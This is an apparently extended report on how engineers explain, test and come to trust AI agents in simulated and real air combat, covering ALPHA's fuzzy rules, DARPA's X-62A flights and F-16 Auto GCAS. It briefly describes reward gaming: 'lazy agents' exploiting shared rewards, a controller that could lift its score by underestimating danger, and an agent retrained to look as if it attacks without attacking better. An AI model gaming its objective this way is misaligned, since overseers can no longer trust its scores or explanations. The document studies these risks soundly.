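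For an air-combat agent, a better approach is to treat all the inputs that depend on the enemy's position as one. Engineers can move the enemy in the simulator, which then recalculates every distance and angle. The resulting explanation is less detailed, but each situation tested could occur in a fight.

### Stand-in models for the upper policy

Engineers could also fit a stand-in model, or surrogate, to an agent's recorded decisions. To fit a decision tree, they would save thousands of situations and the option the upper policy chose in each, then search for yes-or-no questions that separate the options well. A branch might read "if an opponent is within 5 km and pointing at the aircraft, escape".

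The upper policy is a natural candidate for decision tree extraction because it has only three options, while the lower policies combine 13 headings with nine speeds and the use of weapons. According to EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, partners in a European project extracted decision trees from neural networks that find paths for several agents at once. Path finding has no enemy who tries to exploit the tree's mistakes, so success there is only modest evidence that the method would work in combat.

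The usual measure of a stand-in is its rate of agreement with the network, which can be misleadingly high when one decision is much more common than the others. The best Swiss upper policy ordered attacks 87.1% of the time and escapes 12.9%. A tree with no questions that always answered "attack" would therefore agree with it on 87.1% of these decisions without ever predicting an escape. A tree with 95% agreement would miss nearly two in five escapes if all its errors were missed escapes. Someone who wants to know why a wingman broke off therefore needs the agreement rate for escapes alone.

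The best upper policy is also hard to reproduce with a tree because it has a memory that carries information forward from earlier decisions. It may give different orders in two situations that look identical now because the enemy approached differently. A tree that receives only the current inputs cannot reproduce that difference, however large it is. Engineers could add recent history to the inputs, but the tree would be harder to read.

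Engineers can also put the tree in charge of the simulated team. If it wins far less often than the network, it leaves out something important. A tree that wins as often may still do so for different reasons, so engineers would need to compare each of its decisions with the network's in the situations that the tree's own choices lead to. Small differences add up in a team, because one aircraft's unusual turn changes what all the others have to respond to.

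### Attention maps

Attention is a component that lets a network weight some pieces of information more heavily than others. It calculates a relevance score $s_j$ for each piece $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An attention map displays these weights. If a network gave weights of 0.7 to one enemy, 0.2 to another and 0.1 to a teammate, a reader might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the aircraft turned because of the first enemy. Attention maps are appealing largely because they require no extra explanation method.

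The Swiss fight policy includes an attention component and fought better than a plain network, but that doesn't show that the attention weights explain its decisions. A weight refers to a particular aircraft only if the network keeps that aircraft's data separate until the attention step, rather than mixing it with other inputs in earlier layers.

Another problem is that the attention map shows only part of how the three-dimensional agents get from input to action. Their networks add the output of the attention component to the outputs of two ordinary layers before calculating an action. Information about an enemy can therefore affect the action through those layers even if the enemy's attention weight is close to zero.

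Researchers have tested attention most thoroughly in language software. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that they could often substitute very different weights with almost no effect on the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this did not prove attention useless as an explanation, partly because the substituted weights did poorly in a further test. Both sides would probably accept that a high weight alone doesn't show that a word caused the output. *MACIE* (2025), which proposes a causal method for explaining teams of agents, similarly criticizes saliency and attention in reinforcement learning for highlighting influential inputs without showing what would have happened otherwise.

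### Which aircraft made the difference?

After a team wins or loses, an air force will want to know what each aircraft contributed. This is the credit assignment problem, which Pierron and Lahire list among the main difficulties of training teams. It also affects explanation, because an aircraft's reward may be a poor measure of its contribution.

The two-dimensional study tried a shared reward, in which each aircraft received its own reward plus half of what its teammates received. In training, the rocket-carrying aircraft did better than with individual rewards, while the others did worse. The team also performed worse when tested. The researchers suspected "lazy agents", which learn to rely on their teammates' success for reward. A lazy aircraft can still get a respectable score, so an explanation that used the score to measure its contribution would be wrong.

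Shapley values can divide credit among aircraft as well as among inputs. Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024) use them this way for cooperating teams in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose, using the same numbers as in the firing example, that a pair wins 20% of its fights when both aircraft just fly straight, 50% when only the fast one uses its learned policy, 30% when only the slow one does, and 90% when both do. The fast aircraft then gets credit for 45 percentage points of the improvement and the slow one for 25.

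An aircraft's measured importance to its team depends on what replaces its normal behaviour in the comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, measure importance by how much the team's reward changes when an agent acts at random. Making the aircraft fly straight instead can change its ranking, because an aircraft flying at random may get in its teammates' way, while one flying straight may draw enemy fire. An air force should choose the replacement that fits its question. To find out whether a wingman was worth sending, it should compare the fight with one that leaves the wingman out.

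Contribution is also different from fault. An aircraft can be decisive in a defeat because it did its job well and was in the most important place. Someone investigating one lost fight would learn more by going back to a particular decision and changing it than by averaging over thousands of fights.

### Who had which information?

In the two-dimensional study, the upper policy receives neither the type of aircraft nor its ammunition, and the same network gives orders to both types. At most it could infer the type from speed, since only the rocket-carrying type can exceed 600 knots. If the aircraft with rockets attacks while the other retreats, the upper policy almost certainly did not send it forward because it was better armed. An instructor might still explain it that way, because people who watch a team tend to see a plan.

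It doesn't receive the orders given to teammates either, only their positions, angles and distances. An explanation such as "It held back because its partner was already attacking" could therefore be true only loosely, if the partner's position suggested an attack. While the fight policy pursues the second-nearest enemy, it receives no data on the nearest one, so ignoring a closer threat at that point isn't necessarily a sign of bravery or carelessness.

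The lower policies in the three-dimensional study receive data on the nearest enemy but nothing about teammates. If an aircraft swerves and misses a friendly one, the swerve therefore cannot be explained as the lower policy avoiding a collision. Checking a policy's inputs takes little effort and can rule out many plausible but false explanations, though it can't prove an explanation true.

The Swiss agents are trained with a critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps improve the policy, which chooses the actions. In the two-dimensional study, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the interacting aircraft, but the policy receives only its own aircraft's observations. An engineer who used the critic's estimates to explain a turn could therefore cite an enemy that the aircraft had no data on. Reward decomposition in teams has the same problem if the separate value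 estimates come from a critic of this kind.

Engineers could investigate why the roles were divided as they were by swapping the two aircraft's positions in the simulator and rerunning the moment many times. If the aircraft now in front attacks, the roles depended on position. They depended on aircraft type if the F-16 attacks from either position. This second result is quite possible in the three-dimensional study because each type has its own upper policy.

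The order of events also matters. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* presents a tool that displays agents' recent decisions with the inputs and actions that influenced them. Such a timeline would help an investigator see whether the wingman turned before or after its partner. It would not by itself show that one turn caused the other, since both aircraft may have reacted to the same enemy.

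### Testing an explanation

The most relevant warning comes from a study by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen of saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, and people had concluded that the agent aimed for tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with it, so the original map was poor evidence for that conclusion. They recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations.

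Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised an even simpler check for networks that classify images. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some saliency methods still produced almost the same maps. Those maps mostly outlined shapes in the picture, so they could hardly explain what the network had learned to do with them.

Neither experiment involved aircraft, but both suggest how to test an explanation of one. Suppose a wingman with the two-dimensional Swiss design turns away, and an attribution method gives most of the credit to an enemy that was pointing at it. A reasonable test would go as follows:

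1. Find the moment when the upper policy ordered the escape. This may be several steps before the visible turn.
2. Restore that moment, including the policy's memory, and rerun it many times to see how often it orders an escape without any changes.
3. Turn the enemy away in the simulator and recalculate every input that depends on its heading. Change the previous few moments in the same way, or the memory will still contain an enemy that was pointing at the wingman.
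4. Rerun the decision, and compare the result with an equally large change to something that the explanation rated as unimportant.
5. Repeat all this for hundreds of escapes, and run the attribution method on a network with random weights as a control.

The explanation has identified a factor that influences the policy if turning the enemy away cancels 85% of the escapes and the comparison change cancels 5%, but not if both cancel about 20%.

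For a team, engineers also have to decide whether to change the simulated situation or only one aircraft's inputs. If they make the enemy turn away in the simulation, the wingman's teammates will respond too, and the wingman may then respond to them. This shows how the enemy's heading affected the fight, which is probably what a planner needs to know when asking why the team lost. Changing only the wingman's inputs shows what its own policy reacted to, which is what a commander needs to know when asking why the wingman left.

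The tests should include situations in which the agents are known to behave oddly. In the Swiss studies, aircraft using a policy meant for fighting fled when one side outnumbered the other, so an explanation method might pass in even fights and fail in uneven ones. Engineers should therefore report results separately for each kind of situation. They should also repeat the tests with noisy or missing radar tracks before relying on the method for a real aircraft.

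## Agents built to be readable: fuzzy rules, decision trees and layered policies

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy it describes, so even if engineers test it by rerunning hundreds of decisions, it may be wrong in situations they didn't test. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building agents that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

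### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model in every case, people could use it instead. And a user who knows that an explanation is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether it is right about the decision at hand.

Rudin argues that opaque models, usually defended for their better performance, need not outperform readable ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as ages or distances, rather than raw pixels. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. On records from a Florida county, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

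Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. That condition matters in air combat, because an air force might accept an opaque wingman if it is more likely to win. Most agents receive angles, distances and speeds, which suit her argument. But her main examples are single predictions, while a fighter makes thousands of linked decisions against an enemy who looks for weaknesses in them. In 2022 Rudin and her colleagues listed interpretable reinforcement learning among ten major challenges for the field.

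### How ALPHA's rules work

The best-known readable air-combat agent is ALPHA, which the company Psibernetix developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe it as an opponent for pilots to train against in simulated fights beyond visual range. The longer-term aim was for ALPHA to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones.

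ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An ordinary rule might count a launch computer's confidence as "moderate" from 40 to 60 and not at all outside that range, so a change from 60 to 61 could reverse a decision. A fuzzy rule uses a membership function, which gives each value a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One possible function for "moderate" peaks at 50 and falls to zero at 30 and 70:

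$$\mu_{\text{moderate}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|x-50|}{20}\right)$$

A confidence of 55 is then moderate to degree 0.75. If "high" rises from 0 at 50 to 1 at 70, the same confidence is also high to degree 0.25.

The paper gives an example of a rule: fire if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the accuracy of the mission's kill shots is very high. Suppose 72% of those shots have hit, which is "very high" to degree 0.6 and "fair" to degree 0.4. A common way to combine two conditions is to take the smaller degree, so this rule fires with a strength of 0.6. The other combinations of labels need rules too. With invented outputs for those, the calculation looks like this:

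| Launch confidence | Accuracy so far | Output | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.75) | Very high (0.6) | Fire | 0.60 |
| Moderate (0.75) | Fair (0.4) | Hold | 0.40 |
| High (0.25) | Very high (0.6) | Fire | 0.25 |
| High (0.25) | Fair (0.4) | Fire | 0.25 |

If "fire" counts as 100 and "hold" as 0, the average weighted by strength is 73, and an agent with a threshold of 50 would shoot. If accuracy drops to 62% and nothing else changes, the average falls to 38 and the agent holds its fire. An engineer can see from the table that the agent needs more confidence before it fires again because recent shots have missed. This explanation is faithful because the rules in the table produced the decision.

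### A tree of small rule sets

A fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of labels, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. ALPHA considers more than 150 inputs. With three labels for each, a single rule set would need $3^{150}$ rules, or about $4\times10^{71}$.

Psibernetix therefore divided the problem into a tree of small rule sets, each of which passes its output to others. The tree has branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. The defensiveness branch estimates the danger a particular threat poses to an aircraft, from 0 to 100%. Its first rule set combines the horizontal distance with the altitudes of the two aircraft to give an effective range. The second combines that range with the threat's direction and rate of turn. With three labels per input, the two sets need 54 rules in total, while a single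 set with all five original inputs would need 243.

However, a high, distant enemy and a low, nearby one may have the same effective range, and the second rule set then can't treat them differently, even if a pilot would. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that splitting a problem risks missing such interactions, but expect good design to minimise that risk.

The defensiveness figure is useful for explanation because several decisions depend on it. It alone determines when ALPHA fires a missile defensively, and which aircraft evade when a hostile missile's target is unknown. In one published fight, ALPHA's aircraft fired no defensive missiles even though the enemy shot at them repeatedly. The researchers could conclude that defensiveness had stayed below the threshold for firing. With a neural network, they would have had to guess at the reason or run further tests.

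### How the rules evolve

A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, tuned many of these numbers. It starts with a population of controllers that have different settings, runs each one in the combat simulator, and scores the results. It then combines and randomly alters the more successful controllers to produce the next population. In the example above, the algorithm could change the points 30, 50 and 70 that define "moderate", as well as the output of each rule.

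The method grew out of work on uncrewed aircraft that attack ground targets. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014) presents LETHA, a forerunner in which a genetic algorithm created the rules and tuned the membership functions. In *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (2015), Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch applied fuzzy trees to a squadron. Psibernetix trained ALPHA on an inexpensive desktop computer with EVE, a program that is itself a fuzzy tree. ALPHA trained first against the laboratory's older controller and later against fixed versions of itself.

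The training score counts kills and losses, and also subtracts the defensiveness of ALPHA's aircraft throughout the fight, so a controller that wins safely scores higher than one that barely survives. It is unclear from the paper whether EVE also tunes the rules that calculate defensiveness. If it does, a controller could raise its score by underestimating danger.

Evolution can also change what the labels mean. After training, "moderate" might cover everything from 40 to 90, even though the rule's wording is the same. To understand an evolved rule, engineers need to look at its membership functions as well as its words.

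### The fights against Gene Lee

ALPHA became famous for beating Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel. The paper describes Lee as a former air battle manager, although he is sometimes called a fighter pilot. It says he was a weapons school graduate who had controlled or flown in thousands of intercepts, some from a fighter cockpit. Lee easily beat the laboratory's older controller, but against the mature version of ALPHA he never scored a kill and lost every time after long fights.

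In the published scenario, ALPHA controls four red aircraft against two blue ones. Each blue aircraft carries eight missiles, some with a longer range than any red missile, and has support from a radar aircraft. Each red aircraft carries four missiles and must rely on its own sensors. Each side therefore has 16 missiles, and ALPHA's larger number of aircraft partly offsets its disadvantages in range and information.

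These fights are good evidence that ALPHA was much stronger than the controller it replaced, but weaker evidence that it could beat fighter pilots in general. Lee co-wrote the paper and had helped devise ALPHA's tactics, and the paper doesn't give the number of fights. In the company's tests, human operators controlled both blue aircraft through a simple interface that gave them what the paper calls a "modest, but reasonable" amount of control. Two pilots in proper cockpits might have done better.

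The fights didn't test readability either. Ernest and Cohen expect ALPHA to be an extremely easy teammate to work with because its rules use words, but they report no experiment in which pilots read the rules or predicted what ALPHA would do. The paper includes one complete rule and no membership functions, and leaves formal results to later publications, so outsiders can't use it to check how readable the whole agent is.

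The most promising claim for a certifier is that Psibernetix could convert the rule sets into formal logic and then use a model checker, a program that searches for any input that breaks a stated requirement. One such requirement might be that ALPHA never fires below a certain level of confidence. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the requirement holds for every input, which random testing can't show. But the paper doesn't list any requirements that ALPHA has been shown to meet. A proof about the rules also wouldn't show that the sensors were right or that the requirement was sensible.

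Such proofs are also possible for some neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 nodes each, though many combat networks are far larger.

### Named specialists

PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, is readable in a more limited way (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*). Its upper policy, the policy selector, chooses one of three lower policies ten times a second, and the chosen policy works the controls 50 times a second.

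The "control zone" specialist tries to get behind the enemy, where the enemy can do little to shake it off. The "aggressive shooter" earns the most reward for shots at close range, from any direction, even if they expose it to a counterattack. The "conservative shooter" earns the same reward for shots at any distance within range, so it tends to keep a firing position even if each shot does little damage. Lockheed trained the specialists separately, with advice from fighter pilots on the rewards, then froze them and trained the selector.

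A log of the selector's choices would be easy to read. It could show that PHANG-MAN switched to the aggressive shooter, but not why it switched or why the shooter turned left. Those decisions come from neural networks with a hidden layer of 7,168 nodes in the selector and 12,288 in each specialist.

The specialists' names can also mislead. The aggressive shooter is the less aggressive of the two shooters when evading, because its reward penalises being shot at from far away less than being shot at from nearby. Each specialist can fight a whole battle alone, so its label rules out few behaviours. A pilot couldn't follow a display that might change ten times a second, although an average over a few seconds might be useful.

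In 100 test fights against each shooter, the layered agent that entered the contest beat the conservative one 62 to 26 and the aggressive one 65 to 16, with the rest drawn. It then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Dividing an agent into named parts can evidently improve its performance, but the inner workings of these parts are not readable.

Pope and colleagues also found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but they accumulated over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team reduced the effect by cutting off the extra decimal places. An investigator rerunning a decision after a mission would therefore need to use the same type of processor as the aircraft, or confirm that the result isn't sensitive to the change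 of processor.

### An adviser that uses pilots' terms

Basic fighter manoeuvres are standard, named dogfighting moves. In *Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a program that recommends one of these moves to a human pilot. They first analysed which features of a fight pilots rely on, then trained a neural network to choose a manoeuvre based on those features.

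*Development and Evaluation of Transformer-Based Basic Fighter Maneuver Decision-Support Scheme for Piloting* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor. Its network uses 15 features from the last 30 seconds, covering the pilot's own aircraft and its position relative to the enemy, to choose among six manoeuvres. These include the break turn, a hard turn to spoil an attacker's aim, and the high yo-yo, in which a pursuer climbs to avoid overshooting. The network learned from simulated fights flown by the most skilled of three pilots, and it responds within 0.006 seconds.

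The inputs and outputs are in terms pilots know, but the network between them remains opaque. The researchers explain its choices post hoc with Shapley values. These may show the pilot that closing speed counted heavily towards the advice to fly a high yo-yo, but not how much slower the aircraft would have to be for that advice to change, which a fuzzy rule would show.

The stakes are lower here because the pilot can ignore bad advice. Dong and colleagues had a novice fly with the adviser to see whether it improved results. This tested the quality of the recommendations, but not whether the explanations help a pilot spot a bad one. Testing that would require putting deliberate mistakes in the advice.

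### The Chinese agent that "explains itself"

In 2024, Chen's *Breaking the black box* in the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese air-combat agent could explain the decisions it makes during battles. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024) added that an experienced pilot could identify the agent's errors so that it would avoid similar ones.

In the research paper, *基于可解释性强化学习的空战机动决策方法* ("Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning"), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a more modest approach. A separate model infers the agent's intention from its manoeuvres, and the agent doesn't report one itself. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probability of a hidden variable, here the intention, as new evidence arrives.

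In a simplified case with invented numbers, the model might start with a 70% probability that the agent is attacking and 30% that it is evading. The agent then turns away, which it does 10% of the time when attacking and 80% of the time when evading. The new probability of evasion is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1}\approx 77\%$$

This is a sensible way to summarise behaviour, and a pilot watching the aircraft makes a similar inference. But the researchers chose the categories "attacking" and "evading", and the policy may contain nothing that corresponds to either. The explanation is therefore post hoc, and Rudin's criticism still applies to it.

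The method also calculates how important each decision was. The researchers then use the results to modify the reward and the training, and test the new agent in simulation. The abstract doesn't mention a pilot, and the correction it describes happens in training rather than during a fight. If engineers retrain the agent until its inferred intentions look right, it may learn to fly in a way that the model classifies as attacking without getting any better at attacking. The model would then be a poor check on the retrained agent.

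The same group has since studied crewed fighters with uncrewed partners. In *面向智能空战的有人/无人机协同可解释方法*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian network to find the key decisions in a flight, then Shapley values to estimate which inputs mattered for each. They also redesigned the agent's inputs and report that this made the agent easier to interpret without reducing its performance. The redesign is a small step towards a readable agent, because a policy can't depend on information it never receives. The group checked its explanations by removing inputs in simulation. It aims to help pilots understand their uncrewed partners, but the method still needs to be tested with pilots.

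### What does readability cost?

A 2026 Chinese study, *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, allows a fairly direct comparison between a neural network and a readable policy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the network for fights with radar and missiles, and built an explainable model from 16 features of recorded fights. Eight features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the aircraft has locked onto its target. The others are angles, distances, heights and speeds relative to the enemy aircraft or its missile.

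| Agent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Explainable model | 86 | 5 | 9 |

Both agents fought an expert strategy. Their win rates were almost identical, which supports Rudin, but the explainable model lost more than twice as often. If each agent flew 100 fights, chance could easily account for that difference. A real difference would still matter, because an air force that loses 9% of its fights needs many more replacement aircraft than one that loses 4%.

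The comparison also depends on the opponent. Against another learned policy, the same network won only 60% of its fights and lost 23%. An explainable model that does well against a fixed expert strategy may do much worse against an enemy that adapts.

The actions in this study are also easier to interpret than Lockheed's specialists because programmers defined each of the five manoeuvres exactly. "Evade", for instance, means accelerating directly away from the missile while descending. If a decision tree selects it, an engineer can read the conditions that led to the choice and know what the aircraft will do next.

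Readability also depends on size. A decision tree that asks up to five yes-or-no questions per decision has at most 32 endings, which a person could review in an afternoon. With 15 questions it can have 32,768. Someone can still follow the short path to any one decision, but nobody can hold the entire policy in mind. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree that played the video game Pong perfectly, and even that tree had several hundred nodes. ALPHA's fuzzy rules are also harder to follow because several apply at once. With overlapping labels like those in the firing example, up to eight rules can be active in a set with three inputs, and up to 16 in the defensiveness branch.

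Readable rules don't guarantee that people will notice mistakes, either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see how a two-input model worked were better at predicting its output. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. A certifier reading a printed decision tree might have the same problem, so it makes sense to use automatic checks as well.

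Readable agents can be fast. ALPHA could reassess a fight for four aircraft in 6.5 milliseconds on one processor core. Some older mathematical methods are much slower. In *A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) find that differential games, which model a dogfight as equations of pursuit and escape, are easy to interpret but take too much computation for real-time decisions and suit only simple fights.

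Other teams start with readable rules and then give up some readability for performance. In *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote a strategy from expert knowledge for a Chinese air-combat contest. They used it to generate training data and an initial policy, which they then improved by reinforcement learning. The final agent won at least 70% of its fights against each of 12 teams from the contest's last 16. But training may have replaced any of the expert rules, so an engineer can't use them to explain what the finished agent does.

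An enemy who captures a readable agent's rules can read them too, but an opaque policy offers only limited protection, because an enemy can also study how it behaves. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *基于显式对手建模的一对一超视距空战策略认知*, analyse simulated fights beyond visual range and build a readable model of the opponent's strategy. The model shows how likely the opponent is to take each action at a decision point, and how that likelihood changes with the situation. They use it to look for the opponent's weaknesses.

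A wingman's decisions to fire or abandon its target need to be more readable than its small elevator movements, because they affect the pilot's safety and the commander's responsibility. Engineers could use a small rule set or tree for those decisions and let a network fly the manoeuvres. They would still need to test the two together, because a readable order to attack would mislead the pilot if the network responded by fleeing, as some of the Swiss agents did.

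## Accepted without explanations: F-16 collision avoidance and the AI-flown X-62A

Readable rules are one way to deal with an opaque agent. Another is to give people grounds for trust other than an explanation. Two systems have taken control of real fighters on that basis. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an F-16 out of a dive just before it would crash, and operational jets have carried it since 2014. In 2022 and 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

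### How the F-16 decides to pull up

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a general method for keeping complex controllers safe.

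Auto GCAS uses a simple decision rule. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it began its only recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain on a stored map, the system starts the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear of the ground.

The hard part was timing the recovery. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help an unconscious pilot, and their false alarms eroded trust. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated the timing and their anxiety. Engineers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The student was falling by at least 900 feet per second on average, or about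 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the 1.5-second point, so Auto GCAS rarely overrules a pilot's considered decision.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance, which matters because Auto GCAS can't save a pilot who has switched it off.

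As a recovery approaches, pilots also see two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass in front of them that shows flight data. The chevrons show when the system is about to act but not why, which pilots don't need to be told because the system acts for only one reason.

### How pilots came to trust it

Engineers had worked on the F-16's collision avoidance system since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it, according to *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots to find out what had changed their minds, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The main factor was the lack of false alarms. The pilots also valued the system's performance in tests, the chevrons, and a recovery similar to what they would have flown themselves.

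Engineers designed Auto GCAS so that it would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as 98% reliability, but it isn't a success rate measured in service. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might trust the system too much and use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

Test pilots are an unusual group, so the researchers went on to study ordinary F-16 squadrons from 2015 to 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, published the first year's interviews. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises all three years:

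| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced a recovery. If so, about two-thirds still had not experienced one in the third year, and their trust was based largely on training and other people's stories.

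Reputation mattered from the start. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it turned off. Their respect for the test community behind it helped. Lyons calls the Air Force's later release of the video of the student's rescue the tipping point. A subsequent save involving a student and an instructor "sealed the deal". ASASI's presentation, which uses slides cleared for release in 2017, lists four confirmed saves.

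Squadrons also taught pilots to practise the recovery by triggering it themselves with a related function called PARS, so the manoeuvre was familiar before they needed it. The researchers passed complaints to the engineers, who by the third year were preparing a fix for a new kind of nuisance activation.

The rise in trust is probably real, but the study can't show which of these things caused it, because they all happened over the same period and no squadron flew without the chevrons for comparison. The number of survey respondents also fell by almost half. If sceptics were more likely to stop answering, trust would have seemed to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

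Auto GCAS gives no reasons in flight, but an instructor can explain it completely in a few minutes on the ground. EASA would call this latent explainability. Pilots' trust was lowest in the year when they understood the system least. For these reasons too, Auto GCAS does not prove that pilots will accept an opaque machine.

### From a simulated contest to a real F-16

The agents in the X-62A were a much harder case because nobody could fully explain them, even on the ground. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to build trust in autonomous air combat, with dogfighting as the test problem. It wanted its agents to start where fighter pilots do, learning to dogfight before attempting more complicated missions.

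Eight teams entered agents in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, which allowed only guns. According to Pope and colleagues, an agent did damage whenever it held its opponent in a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second of

$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500},\qquad 500\le d\le 3000$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight without a loser after five minutes was a draw.

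Heron Systems' winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The Air Force pilot who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman", Aviation Today (2020) reported. But the agent had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. The scoring also rewarded getting close, since a shot from 500 feet did two and a half times as much damage as one from 2,000 feet.

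In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more. The agents first fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems.

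The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, then to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. By then the programme had completed 21 test flights and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the software within a day.

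Officials withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but it is unclear whether he was referring to the X-62A. The public therefore has almost no evidence of how well the agents fought, although it has some that they flew safely.

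Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the agent with a switch that worked independently of it. They never used the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that takeovers would be rare, especially since the software changed constantly. Even if no flight had needed a takeover and the software had stayed the same, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13% per flight.

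The switch also offered less protection at close range. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft could have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could correct a bad trend early in a pass, but at the closest point safety depended mainly on limits the team had set beforehand.

For the X-62A, acceptance meant that test pilots agreed to fly with the AI agents under controlled conditions. No squadron has had to rely on them. James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, told reporters in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

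### Flight rules written as limits

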